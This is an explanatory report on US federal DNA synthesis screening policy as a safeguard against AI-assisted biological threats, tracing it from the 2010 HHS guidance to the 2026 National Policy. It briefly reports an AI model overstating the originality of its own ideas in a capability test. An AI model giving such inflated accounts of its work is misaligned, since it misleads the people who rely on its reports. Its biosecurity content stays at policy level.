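# US federal policy on DNA synthesis screening as a defense against AI-assisted biological threats

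## How DNA orders are screened, and the voluntary system before 2023

DNA synthesis screening means checking orders for custom-made DNA and RNA before filling them. The company that makes the material, known as a provider, compares each ordered sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins (sequence screening). It also checks that the buyer is who they say they are and has a legitimate use for the order (customer screening). The US government has encouraged both checks since 2010, at first through recommendations and from 2024 through conditions on federal research money. As of July 2026, no country explicitly required providers to screen their customers (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*).

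Policymakers now care about DNA synthesis screening in large part because of artificial intelligence. AI systems can help a person design a biological sequence or plan laboratory work, which raises the fear that people with little training will attempt work that once required experts. But a design can't harm anyone until someone turns it into a molecule, and for most people that means buying it from a provider. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that researchers still regard synthesis as the key place to intercept misuse, even as AI affects nearly every other step.

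### Why the point of sale

A strand of DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, which come in four kinds, and its sequence is written as a string of letters, one for each nucleotide. Federal documents use "synthetic nucleic acids" to cover both DNA and RNA, a close chemical relative. A researcher who needs a gene sends its sequence to a provider, which builds the molecule and ships it. Short pieces arrive within 24 hours and gene-length DNA in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research partnership. Most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract laboratories. Mehta and Hopkins put the US share of worldwide purchases at 30% to 40%.

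In *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case for safeguards at the point of sale. Its researchers and their partners assessed more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA. A DNA order also reveals something about the buyer's intent, unlike a pipette purchase. Gene-length DNA is hard to make well, so only about 200 companies sell it, a quarter of them in the United States and a third in China, though many more sell short pieces.

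There are doubts about how much buying synthetic DNA would help someone build a bioweapon. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that a segment of pathogen DNA is generally harmless by itself, and only a skilled person could make something dangerous from it. Some specialists have long argued that the real barrier is hands-on laboratory skill, which is hard to write down, and that a determined person could get a pathogen in other ways. IFP acknowledges that there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. The argument that AI makes screening more important is partly a reply to these doubts, since control over materials matters more if software reduces the skill required.

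### One order, from request to shipment

A university virologist developing a diagnostic test might order one gene from a virus on the federal list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government controls because they could severely threaten public health or agriculture. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) described how a provider should handle such an order in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023).

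To establish who is ordering, the provider first collects the virologist's name, contact details, addresses and institution. It checks these against government lists of people and organizations subject to trade restrictions, and does so for every customer, whatever they order.

Software then compares the sequence with large reference databases, one stretch at a time, both as DNA and as the protein it would encode. HHS recommends the "best match" rule, under which the software finds the most similar known sequence for each stretch. If that known sequence belongs to a controlled pathogen or toxin and does not also occur in an uncontrolled organism, as is the case for the virologist's gene, the provider treats the stretch as a sequence of concern, which needs further review before anyone ships it.

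Under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the industry's main screening body, an expert then reviews the match and accepts the order, accepts it subject to more checks on the customer, or rejects it. To check that the customer is legitimate, the reviewer asks what the DNA is for and looks for publications, a grant number, a biosafety officer or other signs of a real research program. The virologist has all of these, so the gene ships. If the reviewer still has doubts about a customer, HHS advises the provider to refuse the order and contact the FBI. In either case, the provider keeps a record of the customer, the sequence, the match and the reason for the decision.

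Most alarms end like this one. Some are mistaken, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives. Others are accurate, but the customer is a researcher who studies the pathogen. In its first guidance, issued in 2010, HHS told providers to look more closely at the customer after a match. A match alone does not show that filling the order would be dangerous. Shorter sequences cause more false alarms because a short string can occur in many organisms, and a reviewer has to spend time on each one.

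### Three grades of obligation

How much of this screening is required depends on the form of the policy. Voluntary guidance is a federal recommendation that no one has to follow. A funding condition binds only those who take federal research money, and it reaches providers indirectly, by limiting where funded laboratories may buy. It therefore does not cover privately financed work, which makes up an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026). A legal mandate is a statute or regulation that binds every covered provider, whoever its customers are.

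Some laws applied to DNA providers even when screening guidance was voluntary. The select agent rules cover the genomes of some listed viruses and the genes for some toxins, so a company needs federal authorization to make or transfer them. Exports of many pathogen genes require a license. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2025) explains that export control is still the main means of enforcement in most countries. It penalizes a company only after regulators find that the company shipped dangerous material abroad without a license. These rules make a provider liable for certain shipments but do not require it to screen orders.

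### From poliovirus to the 2010 guidance

In 2002 three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic material, without starting from live virus. Virologists were not much surprised, but *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that the policy debate changed because a published sequence and a mail-order supplier could now replace a sample of the virus. One of the scientists, Eckard Wimmer, told the *New York Times* that he meant the work as a warning.

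Some companies had already started to screen. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech, a gene synthesis firm, agreed to test a program called Blackwatch that compared orders with the sequences of select agents. But screening was inconsistent across the industry, as a *Guardian* reporter showed in 2006 by having a small fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London address.

By December 2006, a federal advisory board on biosecurity had recommended common screening standards that providers would be legally required to follow. It had also proposed requiring recipients of federal research funds to buy from providers that complied. The interagency group that considered the board's report chose voluntary guidance instead. Its members reasoned that the government could update guidance as the science changed and would not need a regulatory apparatus to run it.

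Companies were meanwhile arguing over how much screening to do. In 2009 two large manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed to drop the human reviewer and check orders automatically against a preselected list of worrying sequences that they would keep up to date. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected, and by September the two firms had withdrawn the plan. In November they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the IGSC. Members agreed to screen the complete sequence of every gene order, have an expert review possible pathogen matches, vet customers and keep records for eight years. Their motive was partly defensive, since the industry hoped that any eventual government rules would be sensible. The consortium revised the protocol in 2017 and 2024.

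HHS followed in October 2010 with its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*. It asked providers to screen every customer and every order of double-stranded DNA, the form in which genes are usually sold. It left out single-stranded oligonucleotides, or oligos, which are mostly much shorter, because HHS judged that dangerous agents were harder to build from them and that screening them would heavily burden their makers.

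The department also kept its definition of a sequence of concern narrow, tying it to select agents and, for foreign orders, to items under export control. Commenters had pointed out that other organisms also carry dangerous genes. HHS agreed but said nobody could yet write clear criteria for identifying them. In a study that year, the National Academies similarly concluded that scientists could not reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease.

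Most providers followed the guidance, at least among the firms that investigators examined. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research center, found in 2015 that compliance was widespread. However, researchers didn't have to buy from compliant providers, even if they had federal funding. Some in the industry thought HHS had asked for less than they were already doing.

### The October 2023 revision

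HHS asked for comments on a revision in 2020. By then, longer DNA had become easier to assemble from short pieces, and more laboratories had their own synthesis machines. The department published a draft in April 2022 and the final text in October 2023.

| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | Double-stranded DNA | All DNA and RNA, single- or double-stranded |
| Length | All orders, compared in stretches of 200 nucleotides | 200 nucleotides and longer, falling to 50 within three years |
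| Sequences of concern | Those specific to federally controlled agents | The same, plus, once practical, others known to contribute to disease or toxicity |
| Audience | Providers | Providers, resellers, machine makers, institutions and users |
| Doubts that persist | Consult the government | Refuse the order and contact the FBI |
| Records | Eight years | At least three years, longer if not unduly burdensome |

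The *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* page from ASPR, the HHS office that wrote the guidance, lists a 50-nucleotide screening window among the changes, but HHS gave the industry until October 2026 to adopt it. HHS also asked providers to consider a customer's short orders together, since pieces that mean little on their own may combine into a sequence of concern.

Benchtop synthesizers make DNA or RNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so once one is installed there may be no further sale at which to check a sequence. HHS asked manufacturers to vet buyers and to build in sequence screening, user authentication and a log of what each machine makes. It also asked them to track transfers of the machines. Commenters on the draft had questioned how this tracking would work over a machine's whole life, and the final text let manufacturers choose their own method.

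Resellers, which resell what they buy from a provider, had not been a particular concern in 2010. HHS now asked them to screen orders and verify customers as providers do. It also addressed end users, the people who handle the material. It said a scientist who passes a sequence of concern to a colleague should confirm that the colleague has a legitimate use for it and keep a record of the transfer. HHS did not ask anyone to report such transfers to the original provider.

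In the revision, HHS recognized that comparing sequences with those of known pathogens could miss a harmful protein of wholly new design. It encouraged work on software that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence does, but set no standard for such software. Everything in the document, including the length rule and the machine logs, remained a recommendation.

### What screening costs, and who does it

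Screening customers costs more than screening sequences, especially when the software flags an order. Acelas and colleagues cite British estimates of £0.10 per gene-length order for sequence screening and £0.95 for customer screening, rising to £0.53 and £73 for a flagged order. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes €100 for the legitimacy checks on a flagged order, which its researchers call conservative because some companies cite $20.

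AI may lower this cost. Acelas and colleagues gave two human screeners and several language models 41 profiles based on real researchers, each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Manual screening cost $14.04 per customer. The best model, with a person reviewing its report, cost $1.18 and was about as accurate (90.2% against 89.0%). The comparison excludes later correspondence with the customer, which is partly why the manual cost is so far below £73. It also covers only researchers with a public record, and in a small side test with a deliberately deceptive profile, most of the AI set-ups missed a warning sign.

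Even a small screening cost matters when prices are falling. Companies told HHS in 2020 that screening made up a growing share of the cost of making oligos, because synthesis was getting cheaper and expert review was not. A firm that doesn't screen can charge less, and may deliver sooner, than one that does. The public gets nearly all of the benefit of screening, and a company that ships a dangerous order may never be identified as the source. IFP reports that responsible providers have repeatedly asked governments to remove the competitive disadvantage they face from screening.

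The number of firms that skip screening is hard to establish. RAND's researchers cite a 2026 map by IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization, that lists 1,000 companies in 81 countries. Only 69 are known to screen and 16 are known not to; outsiders have no good information about the other 915. The figure most often quoted to suggest that screening is widespread is that IGSC members hold about 80% of the gene synthesis market. It comes from IGSC's 2009 founding announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, and RAND's researchers found that no one has verified it. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, cites expert estimates that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened.

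These figures conflict less than they seem to, because some are based on the number of companies and others on the amount of business. Five large firms, all IGSC members, take roughly 45% to 50% of worldwide gene synthesis revenue, according to one estimate that RAND cites, so a few companies that screen can cover many orders. Small sellers matter more for security than their revenue suggests, since someone with bad intentions needs only one of them. A company that says it screens also may not screen well, and Franz and colleagues note that the industry has no formal oversight of quality.

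RAND also modeled screening policies for the European Union and estimated annual net benefits of €193 million for voluntary guidance, about €1.1 billion for a funding condition and about €4.6 billion for a legal mandate. These amounts depend heavily on guesses about rare catastrophes, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts themselves. The Venter Institute had already identified a funding condition as an option for the United States in 2015. It said federal grantees and contractors bought so much of the country's double-stranded DNA that restricting which sellers they could use would give sellers a strong reason to screen. HHS's 2023 guidance did not include such a restriction.

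## The 2023 AI order and the 2024 Framework

Seventeen days after HHS published its revised guidance, President Joe Biden ordered the purchasing restriction that the guidance lacked. He did so in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, a long order on artificial intelligence that also covered cybersecurity, the labeling of AI-made images and visas for AI specialists. Section 4.4 dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and half of it was about orders for synthetic DNA.

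### Why an order on AI dealt with DNA

The order justifies screening on the grounds that the risk of someone misusing synthetic nucleic acids "could be substantially increased by AI's capabilities in this area" (Federal Register, 2023).

*Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, distinguishes between two kinds of AI. A chatbot can help someone gather information and plan. A biological design tool, such as the protein model AlphaFold, predicts or engineers biological molecules, and someone could use one to design a new toxin or pathogen. Neither makes anything physical, so the user still has to obtain the DNA, and the sale is an opportunity to screen the order.

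Screening DNA orders also works whichever AI model the buyer used. Elsewhere in the executive order, Biden's officials noted that people may remove the safeguards from models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are publicly available. A DNA provider can still refuse an order placed with the help of such a model. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats safeguards on AI models and oversight of DNA synthesis as two separate, critical choke points.

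If chatbots increase the number of people who might try to order something dangerous, screening becomes more valuable. But AI design tools could make it less reliable because, as HHS had recognized, a newly designed sequence may not closely resemble any known threat. Soon after the order came out, CSET's analysts warned that lists of dangerous sequences are likely to be incomplete and that capable people could get around them.

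### What each agency had to do

Biden gave the main task to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

| Agency | Task | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OSTP | Write a screening framework, including ways to identify dangerous sequences, verify that screening works and report suspicious activity | 180 days after the order |
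| NIST | Begin work with industry on technical specifications, implementation guides, database security and methods of checking compliance | 180 days after the order |
| Agencies that fund life-sciences research | Require funded researchers to buy from sellers that follow the framework | 180 days after the framework |
| Department of Homeland Security | Evaluate how AI could help people make CBRN weapons, and report to the president | 180 days after the order |
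| Department of Homeland Security | Develop a way to stress-test screening, then report on the results every year | 180 days after the framework |
| Department of Defense | Commission a National Academies study of how AI raises and lowers biological risks | 120 days after the order |

For its share of the work, NIST signed a two-year research agreement with EBRC, the engineering biology consortium, to develop screening standards and tools, according to HDIAC, a Defense Department information center.

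### Whom the Framework bound

OSTP issued its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on April 29, 2024. It required researchers and institutions with federal life-sciences funding to spend that money on synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers only if the seller adhered to the Framework. Agencies were to write this requirement into the terms of their awards. Agency heads could make case-by-case exceptions for health or national security reasons, in consultation with OSTP and the FBI (OSTP, 2024).

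The 180 days allowed for this ended on October 26, 2024, but in September OSTP added a grace period until April 2025. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* gave April 26, 2025, as the compliance date for new grant applications. President Donald Trump had revoked the order behind the Framework that January, but the Framework was still in place.

The Framework covered more than gene synthesis companies. OSTP's definition of a provider also included contract research organizations, university core facilities that make DNA for other laboratories, and "cloud labs," whose customers run experiments remotely through software. It excluded scientists who made DNA for colleagues as part of a collaboration. Providers that sold through resellers had to ensure that the Framework's rules were still followed.

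### What sellers had to do

OSTP set six conditions for adherence. It phrased them with "should" rather than "must," because no seller was legally obliged to meet them.

Providers had to screen every DNA or RNA order of 200 nucleotides or more, whether single- or double-stranded, one 200-nucleotide stretch at a time. OSTP adopted HHS's "best match" rule and its narrow definition of a sequence of concern, which covered only select agents and, for international orders, items on the Commerce Department's export control list. Providers could choose their own software but were to apply NIST standards where these existed.

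In September 2024, OSTP clarified the two levels of customer screening. Providers had to establish the identity of every customer. If an order contained a sequence of concern, they also had to verify that the customer and their institution were legitimate and that the customer had a real need for the material. The order form had to let customers declare that they were ordering a sequence of concern. Providers had to ask whether the customer would pass it on and, if so, check the recipient too.

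Under this arrangement, customer screening depends partly on sequence screening. If the software misses a dangerous sequence, the provider has no particular reason to ask what the customer wants it for.

To adhere to the Framework, manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers had to vet buyers and track the machines, which HHS had previously only advised. They also had to sell the machines' proprietary chemicals only to legitimate users, even for machines bought before the Framework existed. This condition gives manufacturers another chance to check on machines they have already sold.

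The remaining conditions were mostly administrative. Sellers had to report potentially illegitimate orders, to an FBI field office where appropriate, and keep screening records for at least three years. They also had to protect customer data and any databases of dangerous sequences, and attest that they were doing all this.

### The changes planned for October 2026

OSTP scheduled stricter rules for October 13, 2026, exactly three years after the HHS guidance, which had set the same timetable as a recommendation.

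| | From April 2024 | From October 13, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum length and screening window | 200 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides |
| Sequences of concern | Those that best match a regulated pathogen or toxin | The same, plus sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever their source |
| Several orders from one customer | No duty to consider them together | Detect short pieces that could form a sequence of concern when joined |
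| Benchtop synthesizers | Vet the buyer | Also build in screening that runs before synthesis |

In the Framework's definitions, OSTP stated that sequences of concern "will include" the additional ones, but it asked providers only to "make efforts to implement a mechanism" for screening them. There was no official list to screen against. An interagency group was to review the science before the deadline and recommend any updates. OSTP offered three considerations for choosing sequences: the evidence that a sequence causes harm, how widely people know what it does, and how easily someone could misuse it.

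In September 2024 OSTP also loosened the rules slightly by letting providers exempt sequences that met the definition but posed no known risk of disease or toxicity. Providers did not have to verify the legitimacy of customers who ordered these sequences.

A May 2025 executive order called for replacing the Framework long before the October 2026 date, and the successor policy arrived about three weeks after that date.

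### A rule on buyers to change the sellers

The Framework was meant to influence screening well beyond federally funded research. A provider that skipped screening to undercut its competitors would lose sales to federally funded laboratories, which employ most of the country's academic biologists. A company that screens for those customers has already paid for the software and trained the staff, so it has little reason to maintain an unscreened service for everyone else. OSTP anticipated that other research funders might adopt the same requirements. Mehta and Hopkins expect a similar effect abroad, where companies that want American customers may start screening even without a treaty.

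Universities also faced pressure to buy from compliant sellers. Many laboratories have both federal and private money, and in the months before the deadline it was unclear whether they could use the private money to buy from a seller that didn't comply. The Johns Hopkins center advised them to make all purchases from compliant sellers, for simplicity as well as biosecurity.

But the Framework did not guarantee this wider effect. OSTP tied the six conditions to purchases made with federal life-sciences funding, so on a literal reading a company could adhere while leaving its other orders unscreened. A company with few federally funded customers could ignore the Framework altogether. CSET's analysts pointed out that the funding rule would not cover a lone attacker who had no federal grant, or who had one but bought the DNA with other money. They wrote that if such an attacker is the concern,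 Congress would have to make screening universal.

Self-attestation was a weakness even among the companies that the Framework did reach. A seller attested by posting a statement on its website or sending one to the customer and the funding agency, and OSTP did not ask for supporting evidence. In its *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, the DNA maker Molecular Assemblies acknowledges the purchasing rule, "self-attests to complying" with the Framework and agrees to update the statement if anything changes.

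The Framework's September 2024 revision added some formalities. Someone with authority had to sign a company's attestation and name a contact, and the company had to renew the attestation by January 1 each year and promise to tell customers if it stopped complying. These changes made it clearer who was responsible for a false statement, but they didn't help anyone detect one. A company could also attest honestly and still have poor screening software, since no outsider had to test it.

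Biden's order had asked for "verifiable" screening and had also suggested that agencies could apply the funding rule through attestation. Attestation was quick to set up, and when the Framework came out, NIST had not yet developed the standards an auditor would need. OSTP said it would keep exploring independent audits. The Trump administration later took much the same view of the problem. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* quotes the administration's plan as calling for enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation."

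### Has AI given novices the know-how?

In 2023, the idea that chatbots would help untrained people do dangerous biology was mostly a prediction. The largest public laboratory test of it was *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026), a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The researchers set five tasks, three of which covered the core work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and told participants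 only the goal of each task.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that this surprised many experts, who had expected AI to help more.

However, the trial had only nine successes in total, too few to measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing human cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.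 In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

In the cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, participants had to work out which material to request, the step just before DNA orders are screened. Those with AI submitted their first requests sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right material, because in mid-2025 the models frequently gave them incorrect sequences.

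The trial is good evidence against the strongest claims about the chatbots of 2025, but it tested only novices and provides little evidence about the chatbots of late 2026, which are several generations newer. For work done entirely at a computer, however, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI already outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes experts too.

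AI companies now rate their own models as a greater biological risk than the trial would suggest. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. In September 2026, the company placed Claude Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but, with some uncertainty, not at CB-2. It had earlier concluded that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors."

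Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. In one of its tests, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overstated the originality of its ideas. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on these results, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the verdict but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

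OpenAI rates its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, High for biological and chemical capability, one level below its top rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio's outside evaluation, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found Astra highly capable in biology but not distinctly more capable than earlier models.

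These ratings rest largely on the companies' own tests and judgment, and someone with a written plan may still be unable to make a working pathogen. Even so, the ratings support the case for screening more than the trial does. A person at the CB-1 level is trying to make a known weapon, and sequence screening is best at recognizing known pathogens. Screening would be much less dependable against a CB-2 threat, where the weapon is new.

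Companies also restrict what their models will do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released in two forms, one with strong biology safeguards for everybody and one for organizations that apply for access. But credentials are an imperfect guide to whether a user can be trusted. In September 2026 the company said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. DNA providers have a similar difficulty, since institutional affiliation is one of the main things they look for in a customer.

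### Can screening recognize what AI designs?

Direct evidence now supports the concern about design tools. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that the screening software they tested missed some AI-designed versions of harmful proteins, and that software updates improved detection but still didn't catch them all.

One proposed response is to screen by predicted function. The software would estimate what the protein encoded by an order does, rather than look for the known sequence the order most resembles, and flag the order if the protein seems to be something like a toxin. OSTP allowed for this in the Framework by planning to review the rules every two years in light of progress in recognizing sequences that do the same job as a known threat, predicting what unfamiliar sequences do, and screening without a database of pathogens.

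Function is harder to write into a rule than similarity. A match with a regulated virus gives the reviewer a name to look up, but a prediction of function has a margin of error, so someone must decide how much suspicion justifies delaying an order. A low threshold would catch more threats but also send more harmless research to human reviewers. Widening the definition of a sequence of concern also requires compiling sequences known to cause harm, and OSTP warned that people with bad intentions might try to steal such a collection.

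Watermarks help providers recognize designs that are probably safe. *Innovation Enables Responsibility* (2026), from the nonprofit security organization Nuclear Threat Initiative, outlines a proof of concept that Google DeepMind has developed, called SynthID Bio. As a design tool generates a protein, an algorithm adjusts some of its amino acids, the units that make up proteins, to form a hidden pattern without degrading the protein's function. A provider with the right key can detect the pattern and check it against what the customer has said about the order.

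A watermark gives some assurance that an order is safe, provided that only design tools with good safeguards add it. This could save providers time, since they increasingly receive AI-designed sequences whose safety they can't otherwise confirm. The absence of a watermark is much less informative, because natural sequences don't have one and neither do designs from tools whose developers never adopted the system, which a careful attacker would choose. NTI's analysts therefore present watermarking as an addition to sequence and customer screening, and acknowledge that it does not prevent deliberate misuse by itself.

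## From the May 2025 order to the 2026 National Policy

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025. That cancelled the order's instructions but not the documents agencies had already written under it, including the Framework. Agencies had also started building the Framework into their own procedures. The Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), for example, explained to grant officers how to apply it to life-sciences awards.

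The main loss was the annual stress-testing that Biden had ordered the Department of Homeland Security to conduct. The Framework's compliance date remained April 26, 2025.

### Executive Order 14292

Nine days after that date, on May 5, Trump signed his own order on biology, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It deals mainly with gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that could make it more harmful or transmissible. In it, Trump accused the Biden administration of overseeing such work too loosely and of approving federal funding for research in China. He did not mention AI. Screening takes up one paragraph, plus a sentence in a section on privately funded research.

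Trump gave OSTP 90 days, until August 3, 2025, to revise or replace its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). He wanted "a commonsense approach" that would encourage providers to adopt "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. The Biden administration had used the second phrase when it announced the Framework. The two administrations wanted much the same kind of screening, and Trump's main addition was enforcement.

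The May 2025 order is enforced through the terms of life-science grants and contracts. A recipient must agree that complying with the order is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The word comes from the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. To win a case under it, the government must show that a false statement could have influenced a payment. A university that has signed such a term will find it hard to dispute that. The university must also accept that a violation by one of its researchers may count as its own. The government may cut off a violator's current funding immediately and bar it from federal life-sciences grants for up to five years.

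These penalties fall on the buyers, so the order, like the Framework, could reach sellers only through their customers.

Trump also ordered OSTP to develop and implement a strategy by November 1, 2025, for risky research done without federal money, including steps to achieve screening "in non-federally funded settings." The Framework had not attempted this. If agencies lacked the necessary legal powers, OSTP had to send the president a legislative proposal by the same date. The order was less demanding than the Framework about how often the policy had to be reviewed. It called for a review at least every four years, a long time in the development of AI design tools, whereas OSTP had planned one every two years.

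Biosecurity specialists mostly liked the screening provisions. In its advice to OSTP, EBRC (2025) strongly supported the language about verifiable screening. NTI's *Executive order on safety and security in biological research holds promise* welcomed the plan to strengthen screening but warned that other parts of the order endangered research that protects Americans from biological threats.

### Fifteen months without a replacement

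Screening returned to AI policy in July 2025, when the administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan called for all institutions with federal research funding to use providers that screen sequences and verify customers, and for the government to enforce this rather than rely on providers' attestations. It also proposed that providers share data to help spot malicious customers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) notes that screening also appeared in the White House's research priorities for fiscal year 2027.

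OSTP did not produce a new framework by August 3. It took another 15 months, during which it was unclear what funded laboratories had to do.

Trump had told OSTP to "revise or replace" the Framework but had not suspended it. On the most natural reading, any grant terms already based on it stayed in force, so a laboratory that had agreed to buy only from attesting sellers still had to do so. But the notices from the main health agencies did not confirm this. ASPR, the HHS office responsible for the screening guidance, announced on its page for the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that agencies would revise or replace the Framework and that it would update the page when a new one was available. It did not tell grantees whether to follow the old one until then.

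The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest federal funder of biomedical research, was much clearer about a different policy, a set of new rules on dangerous pathogen research. Universities had prepared for those rules to take effect on May 6, the day after Trump signed his order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on May 7, NIH rescinded its notice implementing the rules and said it would stop accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function work. The update did not mention DNA purchases.

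A cautious university would have kept buying from sellers that had attested. Sellers had a harder decision, because the Framework's stricter rules, including the 50-nucleotide minimum, were due to take effect on October 13, 2026. A company that had not upgraded its software could not know whether that date still applied or whether a new framework would require something different.

ARI's *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) criticized self-attestation and called for outside audits and testing. It also recommended that the purchasing rule cover whole organizations and all federal research funding related to DNA synthesis, and warned that "policy whiplash" between administrations could weaken companies' incentive to invest in screening. By mid-2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) had published a letter asking OSTP whether it was considering tighter rules on synthesis and what further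 legal authority it needed. Trump's order had given OSTP until November 2025 to determine what authority it needed.

### The National Policy of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on November 5, 2026. About four months earlier, the May 2025 order had also led to a policy on high-risk pathogen research, described in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The screening policy replaces the 2024 Framework. Once fully in force, it will also supersede the relevant parts of HHS's 2023 guidance, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the compliance training company CITI Program.

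The biggest change is that sellers no longer decide for themselves whether they are acceptable, as they did under the Framework. Federally funded researchers may now buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, only from an Adherent Supplier, a seller that meets the federal requirements. HHS will keep a public list of these suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, which shares responsibility for regulating select agents because some of them threaten crops and livestock.

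The virologist's order for a viral gene would go roughly as follows. Her university checks that the company is on the list. The company verifies who she is and submits the sequence to a verified screener, a service that NIST has tested against its standards. The gene matches a controlled virus, so the screener flags the order and reports it directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. If the company cannot resolve its own concerns about the order, it also reports it. The company keeps records of the screening and of its dealings with her for at least eight years.

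| | 2024 Framework | 2026 National Policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptable sellers | Those that attest to following the Framework | Adherent Suppliers on a public HHS list |
| Minimum length screened | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Screening software | The provider's choice | A screener verified by NIST |
| Sequences of concern | Defined by OSTP, mainly through lists of regulated agents | Determined by a list and algorithm that NIST maintains |
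| Reports to the government | From sellers | From sellers and screeners |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Vet buyers and track machines, with built-in screening due in October 2026 | Machine refuses any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited offline use |
| Penalties for buyers | None beyond the usual grant terms | False Claims Act liability, loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility |

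Some of this will be familiar to the larger companies, since IGSC members already keep records for eight years. The policy also lets providers, manufacturers and resellers meet the requirements jointly, so a reseller may not have to repeat all the work of the company that makes the DNA.

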